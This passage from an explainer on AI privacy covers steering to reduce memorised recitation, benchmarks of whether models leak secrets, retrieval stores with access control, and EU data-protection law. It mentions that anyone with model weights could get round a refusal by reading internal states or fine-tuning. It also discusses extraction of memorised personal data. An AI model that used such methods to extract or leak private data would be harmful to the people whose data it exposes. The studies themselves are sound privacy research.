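and otherwise stays the same. The number β sets the strength of the push. The reference model is no longer needed at this point, so the extra computation is small.

Pythia-6.9B, an open model, reproduced 89% of test passages without steering and 7% with it. But steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting other text, raising its perplexity from 19.5 to 29.2.

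The team also scored how closely the outputs still matched the original passages in meaning by comparing their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), as in semantic deduplication. The "reworded" column below gives the share of outputs that scored above 0.8 without being exact copies. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Steering strength β (Pythia-2.8B) | Exact copies | Reworded | Either |
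|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.535 | 0.307 | 0.842 |
| 1 | 0.248 | 0.356 | 0.604 |
| 5 | 0.107 | 0.259 | 0.366 |
| 30 | 0.046 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

Weak steering cut exact reproduction by more than half, while the reworded share rose from 0.307 to 0.356. The model probably paraphrased some passages that it used to recite word for word. Exact and reworded reproduction together fell by 28%, so a test that counted only exact copies would have made the method look almost twice as effective as it was. Stronger steering reduced both kinds of reproduction.

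The similarity score doesn't distinguish a leaked passage from a harmless text on the same subject, and Zhang and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. The result still adds to the earlier evidence that a filter for exact text can let a reworded secret through. A key is useless once the model rewords it, because every character has to be right, but a reworded passage about someone's divorce still reveals the divorce.

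Steering also had trouble with repeated personal data. The team fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on maths problems mixed with 100 invented customer records, each with an email address, a phone number and an account number. The table shows the results at the strongest setting tested.

| Copies of each record | Full records extracted, before → after | Maths problems solved, before → after |
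|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% → 0% | 60% → 34% |
| 3 | 77% → 1% | 61% → 22% |
| 8 | 100% → 84% | 60% → 47% |

With eight copies of each email address in the training data, the model still produced every address under steering. With one copy there was nothing to suppress, and steering only made the model worse at maths. A gentler version, which acts only after two suspicious tokens in a row, preserved more ability but suppressed much less. Steering may be useful as a temporary measure against recitation, but these results give no reason to rely on it to protect a secret that people have repeated many times.

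### Teaching a model discretion

A model that retains sensitive information could still protect it if, like a person, it could judge when sharing it is appropriate, in line with contextual integrity. For example, Bob can keep Alice's divorce secret without forgetting it, by judging whom he can tell.

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this ability. In the hardest part, the model received the transcript of a meeting in which colleagues discussed a secret about someone who had not yet arrived, such as a health problem or a surprise party. They also mentioned something everybody needed to know, such as a deadline. The model had to write a summary for all the participants, or a list of tasks for the person the secret was about.

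GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, although both were instructed to protect privacy. Both models are long out of date, and this part of the test used only 20 transcripts. It also searched for exact strings, so it could have missed a paraphrased secret.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, June 2026) is a much larger study of what people consider a leak. It used language models to invent situations in which an AI agent reads emails, calendars or stored memories and writes a message for its user. Human annotators compared two possible messages and marked whether each leaked something sensitive or left out something the task required. The dataset has 1,350 pairs of messages and 3,516 annotations from 599 people.

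The researchers tested models on 200 of these situations, first with a plain prompt and then with one that stressed privacy. A message counts as "clean" if it leaks nothing and leaves out nothing important.

| Model | Leaks, plain prompt | Leaks, privacy prompt | Clean, plain prompt | Clean, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 14.5% | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 22.8% | 57.9% | 64.4% |
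| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 30.3% | 37.3% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1% | 52.9% | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| The same model after privacy training | 28.6% | 17.8% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

For the training in the last row, the small Nemotron model wrote four messages for each situation. A frozen copy, given the human annotations, compared the messages in pairs, and training favoured the winners. A penalty for very short messages discouraged the model from protecting privacy by saying almost nothing. With the plain prompt, leaks fell by about half and omissions fell slightly.

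The leak rates are higher than they would be in everyday use because the researchers kept only situations in which models had already leaked. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also the judges, so each marked its own messages. Two annotators gave the same verdict on a leak 78% of the time, so people don't fully agree on what discretion requires.

Private details also become easier to guess as a conversation continues. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models reply on behalf of users with something to hide, then added two ordinary follow-up questions. The share of details that a reader could guess exactly rose by 11.8 percentage points on average when the models had replaced the private detail with a vaguer one, by 8.3 points when they had left it out, and by 3.9 points when they had invented a plausible substitute. The invented substitute protects best because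 it is a lie. A user might accept that in an excuse for a day off, but a model that tells strangers false things about Alice's marriage could harm her in a new way.

All three studies put the private information in the prompt. None tests whether a model can withhold information stored in its weights, and success with prompts may not carry over. A meeting transcript shows who was in the room and what they asked to keep private. A fact learned in training may come without that context, so the model may have no way to distinguish whether Alice's divorce came from a private chat or a newspaper. A public chatbot also usually has no information about who is asking. Anyone with the weights could bypass the model's refusal to disclose something by reading its internal states or training it further.

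Discretion training is therefore a poor substitute for removal, but a model that handles confidential documents needs it anyway.

### Keeping documents outside the weights

A company doesn't have to train a model on its confidential documents to let staff ask about them. It can keep the documents in a separate store and have the system look things up:

1. An employee asks a question, and the system checks who the employee is.
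2. It searches only the documents that this person may read.
3. It adds the relevant passages to the prompt.
4. The model answers from those passages.

If the messages about Alice are in such a store, an administrator can delete them without changing the model. The administrator can also let different people see different records, which a single set of weights can't do reliably. This suits contextual secrets, such as hospital notes that a ward doctor may read but a billing clerk may not.

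The company still has to delete the secret from backups, search indexes, chat logs and any memory feature that has saved an earlier answer. If the company later trains a model on its chat logs, the secret moves into the weights. The store also doesn't remove what the model memorised before the company started using it.

Access rules control who can read a document, but not where the model repeats the facts in it. An employee who is allowed to read the memo about the northern plant can ask the model to draft a letter to a supplier, and the model may mention the closure. Tamber and colleagues measured this kind of leak, in which agents had permission to read the emails and memories they leaked from. One remedy they describe is to filter the data before it reaches the assistant, so that the model drafting the letter never receives the closure date. The filter must then select the information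 that belongs in the letter, which requires the same judgement that the model would otherwise have to make.

For new systems, the best default is still to keep contextual secrets in a store with access control. Developers then have to manage permissions and discretion, where mistakes can at least be corrected, instead of removing secrets from the weights, which nobody can do reliably.

### What the law requires

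The right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only in certain cases, such as when people withdraw consent or an organisation has used their data unlawfully, and it has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, whatever its format, so it includes Alice's divorce as well as her phone number. The right clearly covers stored copies of the messages. Whether it also covers the weights of a model trained on them depends on whether those weights contain personal data.

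Regulators have disagreed about whether language models contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model doesn't store personal data, and that people can therefore direct data protection requests at a system's inputs and outputs but not at the model itself. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, held in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case.

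Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that someone could reasonably be expected to use:

- that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model
- that the model would reveal such data in response to queries, whether or not the user was trying to obtain it

This makes extraction tests legal evidence. A company that publishes its weights has more to prove than one that keeps them on its own servers, because outsiders can attack them in more ways. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the opinion also allows regulators to order corrective measures, including deletion of the model in serious cases. France's regulator, the CNIL, accepted output filters in its 2025 guidance as a possible answer when retraining would be disproportionate.

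Two copyright rulings from November 2025 differed on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. A Munich court held in a case against OpenAI that song lyrics memorised by its models were copies contained in the models. London's High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model which doesn't store the pictures it was trained on is not itself an infringing copy. Neither court decided what counts as personal data, but the Munich court's reasoning would support an argument that a memorised phone number is in the weights.

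The memo about the northern plant names no one, so the GDPR probably doesn't apply to it. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that let a public chatbot train on the memo might struggle to meet the last condition.

Credentials mostly fall under contracts, computer-misuse laws and security duties. If a leaked key gives access to a customer database, the GDPR requires the company to protect the data in it, and revoking the key protects that data far more than removing the key from a model.
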